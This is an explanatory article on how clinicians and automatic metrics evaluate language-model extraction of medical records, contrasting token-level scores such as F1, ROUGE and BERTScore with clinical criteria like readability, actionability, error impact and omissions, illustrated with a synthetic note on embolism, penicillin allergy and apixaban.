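# Clinician Review of Medical Data Extracted by Language Models: Criteria, Methods and the Limits of Token-Level Accuracy

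## What does a clinician check in a language model's extraction?

Some of a patient's medical record is in tables, such as laboratory values, billing codes and the times at which a nurse gave a drug. Much of the rest is prose that clinicians dictate or type, covering the patient's complaints, examination findings, scan results and next steps. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* that someone has to convert this prose into structured information before it can be used for research, decision support or large-scale analysis. Older software did this with rules or models that specialists had to design and maintain for each task. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it from a written instruction and perhaps a few worked examples. The result, called an extraction, is the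 content of a free-text record rearranged into named fields or a structured summary.

Discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write when a patient leaves, illustrate the kind of text a model extracts from. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) processed 300,720 of them from MIMIC, a widely used research database of de-identified hospital records. They identified 24 recurring sections and dropped eight that de-identification had blanked out entirely. The remaining 16 include the chief complaint (the symptom that brought the patient in), past medical history, allergies, medications on admission and at discharge, the physical examination, test results, diagnoses and instructions for after discharge. Their contents vary widely. A results section might hold one line about a negative culture or several pages of laboratory panels and scan findings.

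To turn such text into data, someone first has to write a schema that lists the fields to fill and the values each field allows. For discharge diagnoses, Schwethelm and colleagues needed little more than two lists, primary and secondary. Their schema for the physical examination has fields for the body system, a status such as normal or abnormal, a list of abnormal findings and a time point. For pathology and radiology reports, Spaanderman and colleagues used yes-or-no fields (tumour present or absent), scores from 0 to 5, numbers, free text such as the type of disease, and lists such as reported symptoms.

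The schema limits what a model can extract, because a fact that has no field cannot appear in the output. Schwethelm and colleagues spent most of their design effort on defining categories and gave up on capturing rare cases. They tried using a language model to help design the schema, but the results were unsatisfactory. They also left three narrative sections, including the account of the hospital stay, as verbatim text because they found no reliable way to split them into fields.

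### Forms, summaries and drafted notes

Field extraction fills in a form from the patient's record, while a structured summary condenses the record into short passages under fixed headings for a person to read. A reviewer can check either one against the record. An AI-drafted visit note comes from the conversation between doctor and patient, which software records and uses to draft the note the doctor would otherwise have typed. To check that note, the reviewer needs the recording, a transcript or a good memory of the visit.

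Much of the evidence on what clinicians think of these outputs comes from narrative summaries and drafted visit notes. Findings about narrative text may not hold for structured forms, and vice versa, because a missing allergy leaves a blank field in a form but no visible gap in a fluent paragraph.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% of physicians reported using AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines the 72% who had brought at least one AI application into their practice with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered, although O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, presents it as a use rate. All of these figures are self-reported.

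### A note and its correct extraction

A short invented note is enough to show what can go right and wrong:

> CT: no pulmonary embolism. Penicillin allergy: anaphylaxis. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily; stop 48 hours before colonoscopy.

A pulmonary embolism is a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and CT is the scan that doctors commonly use to look for one. Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can kill. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot and bleeding harder to stop. The patient therefore has to pause it before a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel during which the doctor may cut out tissue. A correct extraction would look like this:

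| Field | Values allowed | Correct extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism on CT | present, absent, not documented | absent |
| Allergy: substance | free text | penicillin |
| Allergy: reaction | free text | anaphylaxis |
| Medication: name | free text | apixaban |
| Medication: dose | number and unit | 5 mg |
| Medication: frequency | free text | twice daily |
| Medication: instruction | free text | stop 48 hours before colonoscopy |

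The right-hand column is a reference standard, the set of answers, usually written by people, against which researchers score an extraction. Writing one is easy for seven fields and three sentences, but harder for real reports. Spaanderman and colleagues had between one and nine domain experts annotate the reports for each disease. When several experts read the same report, they settled differences by discussion or by bringing in another reader. On English reports of soft-tissue tumours, the experts' agreement with one another before consensus was 0.73 out of a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.76 against the consensus. Because experts had to settle differences to produce this standard, some of what counts as a model's error will be a point on which two specialists had disagreed.

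Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors judge each extracted item against the source text, without a prepared answer key. The doctors' labels provide real examples of the main kinds of error.

A hallucination is content in the output that the source record does not support. Some researchers, including Schwethelm and colleagues, call it fabrication. One patient's history listed two hip replacements and then "Stents x2", without giving the stents' location. The model recorded coronary artery stents. Many stents are placed in the heart's arteries, so the guess is plausible, and a hurried reader would probably accept it, leaving the patient's record with a heart condition that nobody had documented.

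Papers define "hallucination" differently, so two published hallucination rates may count different things. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) at Stanford Medicine use the term only for a statement that has no support in the record, such as an undocumented procedure. They call a statement that contradicts the record an inaccuracy, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* uses "hallucination" more broadly and lists clinically consequential omission as one type.

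An omission is relevant information in the source record that is missing from the output. In one case, the doctors found that the extraction left out sliding-scale insulin, which staff dose according to the patient's blood sugar, although it was on the source's medication list. Omissions were the most common error in that dataset. The doctors recorded 231 of them and 14 fabrications across 13,744 judgements of single items. The ratio may well be different for prose, because a form with fixed fields leaves a model little room to invent information. It is also useful to count the two errors separately because a reader who doubts a statement can check it against the record, but nothing in the output prompts a search for what is missing.

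"No pulmonary embolism" is a negative finding, which records that someone looked for or asked about something and it was absent. If the note didn't mention a scan or a clot, the right value would be "not documented", which leaves open whether the patient has a clot. A schema can lose the details of negative findings even when the model follows its instructions. Schwethelm and colleagues, for example, instructed their model to turn phrases like "No wheezing" into a normal status with no findings listed. The extraction then shows that the lungs were normal, but not that the doctor listened for a wheeze.

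### The five criteria

Automatic scores measure how much of an output matches the reference standard. One common family, token-level accuracy, counts matching or correctly labelled tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which language models process text), whatever they mean clinically. Clinicians who review the same output judge it on other grounds:

- Readability: how quickly and correctly the intended reader can take in the output.
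- Actionability: whether the output contains what a clinician needs to take the next step.
- Error impact: how much a mistake could change care or harm the patient.
- Tolerance of hallucinations: how much unsupported content, and of what sort, clinicians will accept before they stop using the output.
- Omissions: which relevant facts from the record are missing.

An output can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. "On anticoagulant, has drug allergy, CT done" is a very readable version of the synthetic note, but a doctor could do almost nothing with it. A verbatim copy of a hundred-page record omits nothing but is close to unreadable. *DistillNote* (2025) reports a similar pattern in narrative summaries of hospital admission notes. A language model graded the summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, fabrication and "clinical actionability", meaning support for medical decisions.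 Summaries written in a single step scored best on relevance and actionability, while a more condensed version scored better on factuality.

The number of errors can also be a poor guide to their severity. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared narrative summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original notes and sorted the errors into inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinical omissions. They found hallucinations and missing clinically relevant information, but rated the errors, on average, as having low potential for harm. The summaries came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the error rates are out of date, but the number of errors and their severity are still separate measures. An average harm rating can also hide a rare error that would injure a patient.

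### The same error in different hands

How much an error matters depends on who will use the extraction and for what. A research registry, for example, pools information on many patients so that investigators can look for patterns. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest using their data to study how a recorded penicillin allergy affects the choice of antibiotics and later infections. The key field in their allergy table is the allergen's name, and no field is listed for the reaction. For the synthetic note, such a table would keep "penicillin" and lose "anaphylaxis", though the original wording would remain in a separate table of raw text. That loss is harmless when counting patients with a penicillin label. But a doctor who must decide tonight whether this patient can have a related antibiotic needs to know about the anaphylaxis more than almost anything else in the note.

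A researcher and a treating doctor would also want different accuracy figures. In the past medical history section, Schwethelm and colleagues found that 95.2% of items were correct, but only 72.8% of cases were free of errors, because a single wrong item means the whole case contains an error. They treat the item-level figure as the main one for cohort research. This is reasonable because a few scattered mistakes will seldom change a result drawn from 300,000 admissions, although mistakes that all lean the same way could. A doctor about to see one patient has only that patient's list, and more than a quarter of the lists contained an error.

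Shah and colleagues describe ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets staff query a patient's record through a language model. Summaries were the most frequent request, at about 30% of queries. In a 2024 pilot, an early version condensed a year of notes for 29 patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic into their symptoms, medications, imaging results and reasons for referral. About two-thirds of the summaries were usable. A doctor reviewing a summary before a visit can ask the patient about a doubtful item, so a wrong date may take a minute to clear up. An undetected omission is worse, since the doctor may never think to ask about the missing information.

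Handover leaves less room for error, because the incoming nurse relies on a short account of what happened and what is due, and may have to act on it before having time to read the chart. The Stanford team also piloted draft shift summaries, which six nurses assessed for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm. Only one-eighth were usable. The two pilots used different data and prompts, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the setting alone, but it is a reason not to assume that a success rate for one use will hold for another.

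Some uses reverse the usual preferences. ChatEHR also screens records for surgical site infections, where the dangerous error is a missed infection, so the team built the screen to miss few infections and accepted many false alarms. A trained reviewer looks at every flagged patient, and the target is for about one flag in ten to be a real infection. By contrast, a clinician would stop opening a pre-visit summary if nine in ten of its statements were unsupported.

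At discharge, the information passes to the patient, and to a family doctor and pharmacist who were not in the hospital. Medication lists often contain errors after a transfer of care, with or without AI. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Cornish and colleagues of patients admitted to hospital on four or more regular medicines. More than half had at least one unintended discrepancy between what they took at home and what the hospital ordered, and nearly 40% of the discrepancies could have caused moderate to severe harm. The last line of the synthetic note says to stop apixaban 48 hours before colonoscopy. If the extraction omits the whole instruction, the patient may arrive for the colonoscopy still taking the drug, and may bleed. If it keeps "stop" but omits "48 hours before colonoscopy", the patient may stop taking it on the day of discharge and be exposed to the clots it was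 meant to prevent.

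## What does token-level accuracy measure?

In its strict sense, token accuracy belongs to sequence labelling, in which a program goes through a note one token at a time and gives each a label, such as "drug name" or "irrelevant". The score is the share of labels that match the reference standard:

- token accuracy = correctly labelled tokens ÷ all tokens

Token-level accuracy is nearly useless by itself on medical notes, because most of a note is irrelevant to any one extraction. Suppose a note has 1,000 tokens and only 30 of them are relevant. A program that labels every token irrelevant extracts nothing but scores 97%. A fairly good program that finds 24 of the 30 and wrongly picks out ten others makes 16 mistakes and scores 98.4%, only 1.4 percentage points higher.

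The usual remedy for this problem, class imbalance, is to give no credit for irrelevant tokens that the program correctly ignored. That leaves true positives (relevant tokens that the program found), false positives (irrelevant tokens that it picked out) and false negatives (relevant tokens that it missed):

- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
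- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of extracted tokens that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant tokens that the program extracted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one, so a program can't score well by extracting everything or almost nothing. The fairly good program has a precision of 24/34, a recall of 24/30 and an F1 of 0.75. The program that extracts nothing has an F1 of 0.

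A language model writes text instead of labelling it, so the scorer has to compare its output with a reference answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, uses two measures for this. Exact match is the percentage of outputs identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 treats the output and the reference as collections of tokens, ignoring their order, and is based on precision and recall. Precision is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the output, and recall is the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the reference.

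Even people's answers to the same question don't always match exactly. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough".

### One scan result, two outputs

The reference for the scan in the synthetic note could be "no pulmonary embolism on CT", which is five tokens if each word counts as one. If a model outputs "pulmonary embolism on CT", it reports a clot that the scan did not show. But all four output tokens are in the reference, so precision is 4/4. The output contains four of the reference's five tokens, so recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.89.

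Another model outputs "CT negative for PE". PE is the standard abbreviation for pulmonary embolism, so a doctor would read this as the same result as the reference. But only "CT" matches, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.22. Exact match scores both outputs as wrong, so it cannot distinguish a reversed finding from a harmless change of wording.

Omitting "no" lowers F1 even less in longer texts. Dropping one word from a reference of *n* tokens gives an F1 of 2(*n* − 1) ÷ (2*n* − 1), which is 0.89 for five tokens and 0.99 for fifty.

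Researchers often evaluate summaries with ROUGE, a family of overlap scores described in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure how many of the reference's single tokens and adjacent pairs of tokens appear in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, even with gaps. These scores originally measured recall, but many papers now also report precision and F1. Word order matters when an output swaps cause and effect, but ROUGE-2 still scores the reversed output above the correct paraphrase here. The reversed output keeps three of the reference's four adjacent pairs, and the paraphrase keeps none.

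Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to deal with paraphrase. They point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", older scores prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. It then measures how similar two tokens are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way:

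- BERTScore recall = the average, over all tokens in the reference, of each one's similarity to its closest match in the output
- BERTScore precision = the same average over all tokens in the output, matched against the reference

F1 combines precision and recall as before. The correct paraphrase should score higher, since "PE" now gets partial credit for its similarity to "pulmonary embolism". But the reversed output still scores very high. If its four shared words match almost perfectly, recall is about (4 + *s*)/5, where *s* is the similarity between "no" and its closest match. Unless *s* is negative, recall can't fall much below 0.8. On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than existing scores did. This is good evidence that it works for everyday paraphrase, but it doesn't show that BERTScore can be used to detect a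 missing "no" in a scan report.

An optional weighting can make the problem worse. It gives rare words more influence by multiplying each token's similarity by the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain the token. If half the references contain "no" and one in a thousand contains a certain drug name, "no" gets a weight of 0.69 and the drug name gets 6.9, so losing "no" counts a tenth as much as losing the drug name.

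| Score | What it measures | "pulmonary embolism on CT" (wrong) | "CT negative for PE" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Is the output identical to the reference? | 0 | 0 |
| Token precision | How much of the output's wording is in the reference? | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Token recall, ROUGE-1 recall | How much of the reference's wording is in the output? | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Token F1 | How far do the two wordings overlap? | 0.89 | 0.22 |
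| ROUGE-2 recall | How many of the reference's word pairs are in the output? | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | How much of the reference's wording is in the output in the same order? | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore F1 | How similar are the words in use and context? | roughly 0.9 or higher | depends on the embeddings |

Two models can be almost equally accurate and still get quite different scores for wording, as a small test in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction* (Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive, 2026) shows. The models answered questions about a single clinical note. Human reviewers judged 78% of GPT-4o mini's answers correct and 76% of Flan-T5 Large's, but their ROUGE-1 F1 scores, which measure word overlap with reference answers, were 0.50 and 0.35. The gap came from recall, as it would if Flan-T5 simply gave shorter answers. One note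 and two old models can't establish how often this happens in general.

### Scoring field by field

When the output is a form, a scorer can check each field separately:

- field-level accuracy = correctly filled fields ÷ all fields

In the embolism example, the schema for the synthetic note allows only "present", "absent" and "not documented" in the CT field. A model that reverses the finding enters "present" and gets no credit for the field, while one that extracts it correctly enters "absent" and gets full credit, however it would have worded the result in prose.

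Scoring by field also catches a correct value in the wrong place. Suppose an extraction of the synthetic note lists apixaban as the allergy and penicillin as the daily medication. It contains the same tokens as the reference, so its token F1 over the whole record is 1.0. Its field-level accuracy is 5/7, because two of the seven fields are wrong. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), an evaluation of simulated medical consultations, penalises this error by comparing each value with the one a family doctor entered in the same field.

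Class imbalance can affect field-level accuracy too. If 95 of 100 scans show no embolism, a model that always answers "absent" is 95% accurate. For fields with fixed categories, Spaanderman and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category. The model in this example is correct on 100% of the negative scans and 0% of the positive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

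Lists have no fixed number of fields, so the scorer has to count extra and missing entries. A simple formula is true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives + false negatives). If the reference lists ten drugs and the output has nine of them plus one the patient doesn't take, the score is 9/11, or 82%.

For free-text fields, the scorer still has to compare wording. Spaanderman and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of the texts and averaged it with the accuracies of the other fields. The combined figure is hard to interpret because a similarity of 0.90 for "disease type" doesn't mean that 90% of the diagnoses were right, but it is averaged as if it were 90% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their metrics may not fully reflect clinical usability.

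Their results by field are more informative. For melanoma, the best model scored 0.98 on the amount of tumour in the sentinel lymph node and 0.96 on the tumour's thickness. It scored 0.30 on whether the report revised an earlier one, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.59. Similarly, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several models matched human accuracy on yes-or-no fields from notes on interstitial lung disease, a group of lung-scarring disorders. Accuracy was lower on fields with more than two categories.

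A low score on a field can also reflect reports that are hard for anyone to read. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) compared GPT-4o and a human annotator against a reference for breast pathology reports. GPT-4o agreed with the reference in every report on whether invasive cancer was present. On the size of the whole tumour, GPT-4o agreed with the reference in 85.5% of reports and the human annotator in 86.7%.

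Parseability is a more basic measure of whether software can read the output at all. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) calculate it by dividing the number of outputs that a standard program can read by the number of documents. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 100% in JSON, a common data format. They did not check the content, and `{"pulmonary embolism": "present"}` is valid JSON even if the scan showed no embolism.

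### Kidney tumour reports and an error ontology

Exact match can mislead even in pathology, where fields often have short answers drawn from a standard vocabulary. *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (Hein, 2025) describes how it misled a team at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, in a study that Hein and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The team wanted to extract tumour subtypes, procedures, anatomical sites and the results of immunohistochemistry, which stains tissue to show which proteins it contains. Exact match gave the same penalty for writing "negative" instead of "positive", which reverses a test result, as for writing "positive, diffusely" instead of "diffuse positive", which changes nothing that matters to the patient.

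The team therefore built what Hein calls an error ontology, a system for classifying every mismatch between the model's output and the human annotations. It recorded where each mismatch came from (the model, the annotation or a gap in the schema), whether it was clinically significant, and its context. The ontology had 13 subcategories, which the post groups under four headings.

One group came from complicated reports. For example, a hospital that sent tissue for a second opinion might label a sample "Specimen B" while UT Southwestern called it "Specimen A", and nothing in the report linked the two names. Better prompts did not fully solve this problem.

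Other mismatches arose because the team still had to decide how detailed each field should be and which term should take precedence. It was unclear which term to enter if a surgeon removed a kidney but the report called the operation a "resection", or if the report described the protein BAP-1 as both "positive" and "intact". Human annotators would have faced the same questions, but Hein found that the model exposed the gaps sooner because it applied the rules consistently.

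Formatting caused many of the minor errors. In 15 of the 28 formatting discrepancies that remained in the final round, the model failed to change "diffusely" to "diffuse". GPT-4o's tokenizer split "diffusely" into three tokens after a line break but two after a space, and the team suspected that this made the model handle the word inconsistently.

The fourth group needed a pathologist. A pathologist who writes "consistent with clear cell RCC", a type of kidney cancer, is making a diagnosis, but in ordinary English "consistent with" suggests doubt. The model applied the ordinary meaning until the team explained the convention in the prompt. Another prompt told the model to focus on the current specimen rather than past medical history. The model then discarded information from the history section even when it was needed to interpret the specimen, so the team had to work out what the instruction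 should have been.

Repeated review changed the human annotations as well as the prompts. According to Hein, after several rounds the macro-averaged F1 for kidney cancer subtype was 0.99 across 3,520 reports. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the subtypes' F1 scores, so a rare subtype counts as much as a common one. The post also reports reasonable results on breast and prostate cancer data but gives no figures.

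The F1 of 0.99 is impressive, but it applies to one field with a limited set of answers. The reference standard also changed along with the extraction method, and Hein notes that an F1 calculated this way means something different from one based on independent annotations. Some of the changes will have removed real ambiguities, but others may have brought the reference closer to the model's usual output. A hospital with different reporting conventions may not get 0.99.

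### The case for automatic scores

Hein regards F1 scores in this setting as "smoke tests" at best, meaning quick checks for obvious faults. Quick checks are still valuable when a team has many versions to compare. Spaanderman and colleagues tried 15 models with six prompting methods on about 4,000 reports, producing more than 360,000 extractions. A clinician who spent one minute on each would need about 6,000 hours to review them, or roughly three years of full-time work. Once experts had annotated the reports, a program could score every combination.

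An automatic score is also repeatable, because the same output and reference always give the same result, whereas doctors can disagree with each other or get tired. In the study by Schwethelm and colleagues, three doctors checked the extractions after the team had frozen its software. They completed 2,210 reviews, each of a section from a patient's summary. If the team later changed the model or the prompt, those reviews would not describe the new output, but the team could recalculate an automatic score in minutes.

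The case for token-level accuracy is strongest for closed fields, such as dates, diagnosis codes, yes-or-no answers and tumour grades. Once a program has put the dates into one format, these fields leave little room for paraphrase, and a value that differs from the reference is usually wrong. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) supports this distinction, although it covers scientific papers, not medical records. Looser matching raised scores most on open-ended tasks, where many answers were nearly right but differed in wording or detail, and made no difference to final statistical answers such as exact counts.

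### Repairs and their limits

An obvious fix for open text is to normalise synonyms before scoring. If a program replaces "PE" with "pulmonary embolism" and "negative for" with "no", the correct paraphrase becomes "CT no pulmonary embolism". Its precision is then 4/4 and its recall 4/5, since only "on" is missing, and its F1 rises from 0.22 to 0.89. The output that reverses the finding also scores 0.89, so F1 still does not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

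Building the synonym list also takes a lot of work. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare clinical notes with the tables in the same patient's record. They had to match the notes against more than 14,000 possible table items. The same blood test could appear as "WBC" in one place and "White Blood Cells" in another, so they built search tools that look for related concepts as well as similar spelling.

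Accepting several reference answers, as Rajpurkar and colleagues do, has the same limitation as normalising. If "CT negative for PE" is an accepted answer, the correct paraphrase gets a full score, but the reversed output still scores 0.89 because it overlaps with the original reference.

Some looser methods score the reversed output higher than the correct paraphrase. *EPPC-OASIS* (2026), which covers messages between patients and clinicians, counts a passage as correctly identified if its Jaccard overlap with the reference (the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts combined) is at least 0.6. The reversed finding would pass with 4/5, and the correct paraphrase would fail with 1/8. The threshold is reasonable for its original purpose of locating the evidence for a code that the scorer checks separately, but it would be a poor test of whether an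 output correctly states what a scan found.

Scoring only the medical terms has a similar problem. *SafeLLM* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for medical terms alongside word-level scores and ROUGE-L. The medical-term scores exclude filler words, but they also exclude "no" unless the software records negation. If it doesn't, an output that drops "no" and reads "pulmonary embolism on CT" still contains every medical term in the reference and gets a perfect 1.0.

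Scoring negation separately detects the reversal. The scorer splits each statement into a finding and a status, so the reference becomes "pulmonary embolism" and "absent". The reversed output has the right finding but the wrong status, and the correct paraphrase has both right once the scorer normalises synonyms. An output should count as correct only if both parts are right, because averaging them would give half marks for reversing a scan result. *EPPC-OASIS* applies a joint rule of this kind to its codes and passages.

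This still depends on reading the status correctly. In "no embolism or effusion", the "no" applies to both findings. "Embolism cannot be excluded" contains a negative but means that an embolism is still possible. A scheme with only "present" and "absent" has no label for that uncertainty, or for a scan that the note never mentions.

Token-level accuracy would give all errors the same weight even if it handled negation perfectly. Giving the apixaban dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg counts as one wrong field, and so does misspelling "anaphylaxis". A scoring program could give the dose more weight, but a clinician would first have to decide how much worse a tenfold overdose is than a spelling mistake.

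## What makes an extraction readable and actionable?

Suppose an extraction of the synthetic note lists "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and omits the instruction to stop the drug. Every word is correct, and the extraction is easy to read. A nurse giving out this evening's tablets may need nothing more, but the extraction isn't actionable for the doctor preparing the patient for a colonoscopy, who has to know when to stop the drug.

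Unlike accuracy, readability and actionability depend on the reader. An emergency doctor can read "No PE on CT" in a second, but it means nothing to most patients. The information a reader needs also depends on who has to act. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a DEXA scan, which measures bone density. If a specialist recommends that the family doctor arrange the scan, a summary for the family doctor has to include that recommendation. If the specialist has already ordered it, the family doctor would like to know but does not need to act.

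Patient leaflets and videos are already scored separately for how readable and how actionable they are. *What Is the PEMAT?*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ, calls material understandable when people of varied backgrounds can explain its key messages, and actionable when they can identify what to do. Its checklist for printed material has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. None of the items covers accuracy, so a leaflet containing false information could still score well.

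Scores for understandability and actionability can differ a lot. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* reports medians of 80% and 60%, respectively, for texts that language models wrote for patients. The recommended minimum is 70% for each. Those texts give general advice and contain no data extracted from a record, so the percentages don't apply to extractions.

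An extraction also can't be more actionable than its source. The synthetic note includes when to stop apixaban but not when to restart it, so even a perfect extraction has the same gap. A schema with a restart field would at least show "not documented", which might prompt someone to ask.

### Three rating forms

Croxford and colleagues, some of whom work for the records-software company Epic Systems, developed PDSQI-9 for summaries that language models write from several clinical notes. Reviewers rate eight items from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no on the ninth, stigmatizing language:

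- Cited: statements have correct citations to the source notes.
- Accurate: the summary contains no incorrect information.
- Thorough: it omits nothing pertinent.
- Useful: it is relevant to the intended reader, at the right level of detail.
- Organized: the order and grouping help the reader follow the patient's course.
- Comprehensible: the language is clear and familiar to the reader.
- Succinct: it is brief and doesn't repeat itself.
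- Synthesized: it connects separate facts into a clinical picture where the case calls for that.
- Stigmatizing: it uses language that blames, labels or casts doubt on the patient.

A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, started from PDQI-9, an older form for rating doctors' notes. Over three rounds they dropped two items, added the items on citations and stigmatizing language, and described what each score means. Three senior physicians then tested the form until they agreed on the wording.

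The team tested it on summaries of very different quality, written from the notes of 200 patients. GPT-4o summarised half of the patients' notes under a random mix of good and bad instructions, and two weaker models summarised the rest under instructions to make mistakes. Seven physicians completed 779 reviews, typically taking about ten minutes for each. Their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst ones were deliberately made bad.

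The paper's main reliability figure is an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 would be perfect. This describes the average score of a panel. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual reviewers after allowing for chance, was only 0.575. A standard formula shows that averaging explains most of the gap. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers, then:

- reliability of one reviewer = *R* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

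With five reviewers and *R* = 0.867, the value for a single reviewer is 0.57. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should expect a value near 0.57.

Agreement also varied by item. Alpha was 0.765 for Cited, which a reviewer can check against the notes, but 0.348 for Useful and 0.146 for Comprehensible. The median score for Comprehensible was 5 and no summary got a 1, so there was little real variation for reviewers to agree on, which explains the low alpha. Croxford and colleagues tried to make the models write incomprehensibly and found it hard. The low alpha for Useful is more troubling, because this item is close to actionability and its scores varied more.

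The ratings also support treating readability and accuracy as separate criteria. In a factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, Comprehensible and Accurate each formed its own group. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) similarly reports that readability was largely independent of clinical quality, while helpfulness was associated with completeness and correctness.

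The second form comes from FRAIT (Framework and Implementation of AI Tools), a Belgian project. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians used it to evaluate summaries of 30 Dutch discharge letters. A physician had altered real letters so that they no longer described any real patient. The form had 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a section was present and had the requested bullet points, and 33 about whether the content was correct and complete. Clinicians who answered no had to mark the problem as missing information, irrelevant detail or hallucination. The form ended with an overall rating from "very bad" to "very good" and space for comments.

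Reviewers gave positive answers to 88% of the questions about layout and 78% of those about content. The gap was widest in the conclusion section, where 98% of layout answers were positive but only 68% of content answers were, mainly because information was missing. The medication section had the lowest content score, also 68%, and the most hallucinations. Most of these concerned whether the patient should start, stop or change a drug, rather than which drug it was. That instruction is the part of a medication list that a doctor acts on. For example, one letter listed vitamin D on admission and didn't mention it at discharge. The model labelled it "unchanged", and some reviewers counted that as a hallucination.

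Nearly 70% of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good". In the study's regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in positive answers to the content questions roughly doubled the odds of a better overall rating, while layout had no detectable effect. Layout may still matter to readers, because the layout questions tested whether the model had followed formatting instructions, and the answer was nearly always yes.

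As with PDSQI-9, the intraclass correlation was high, at 0.945 across all questions, but individual reviewers agreed much less. The median agreement between two reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.36. Deschepper attributes part of the difference to the near-unanimous layout answers. Ambiguous instructions also contributed, since reviewers had different ideas of what "show temporary medication" should produce.

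The third form, from *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026), has seven criteria for rating decision support, in which a model suggests diagnoses and treatments, so it fits extraction poorly. The study tested six models small enough to run on a Swiss hospital's own computers. Three clinicians used the form to rate suggestions for ten neurology cases, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. For translated discharge letters, the team used a different form with six criteria and a yes-or-no question about hallucinations. This form suits extraction better, because a translation also has to stay faithful to its source.

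| Criterion | PDSQI-9 | FRAIT | Decision support, Xu and colleagues | Translation, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Comprehensible, Organized, Succinct | layout, irrelevant detail | structural quality | readability, terminology, structural quality |
| Actionability | Useful, Thorough and Synthesized, in part | no item | relevance of suggested tests | no item |
| Error impact | Accurate, in part (major or minor error) | no item | safety of diagnosis, safety of treatment | safety |
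| Tolerance of hallucinations | recorded under Accurate, no limit set | recorded, no limit set | no item | recorded, no limit set |
| Omissions | Thorough | missing information | no item | completeness |
| Other items | Cited, Stigmatizing | overall rating, comments | accuracy of diagnosis, accuracy of treatment, logical reasoning | accuracy |

PDSQI-9 has the broadest coverage, but it has no separate item for actionability. Reviewers assess it mainly through the Thorough item, because the instructions define a pertinent omission as missing information that would prompt an action. A summary with one such omission can score no higher than 3 out of 5 on that item. The missing apixaban instruction would therefore lower the score if the reviewer read the source note and noticed the omission.

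### Readability by formula and by reader

A readability formula estimates how hard a text is from features that a program can count. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives the result as a US school grade:

- grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. "Stop apixaban two days before your colonoscopy" has seven words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 12.4. "Do not stop apixaban before your colonoscopy" has the same counts and the same grade, though it is the opposite instruction. "No PE on CT" has a grade of about 4 because abbreviations are short.

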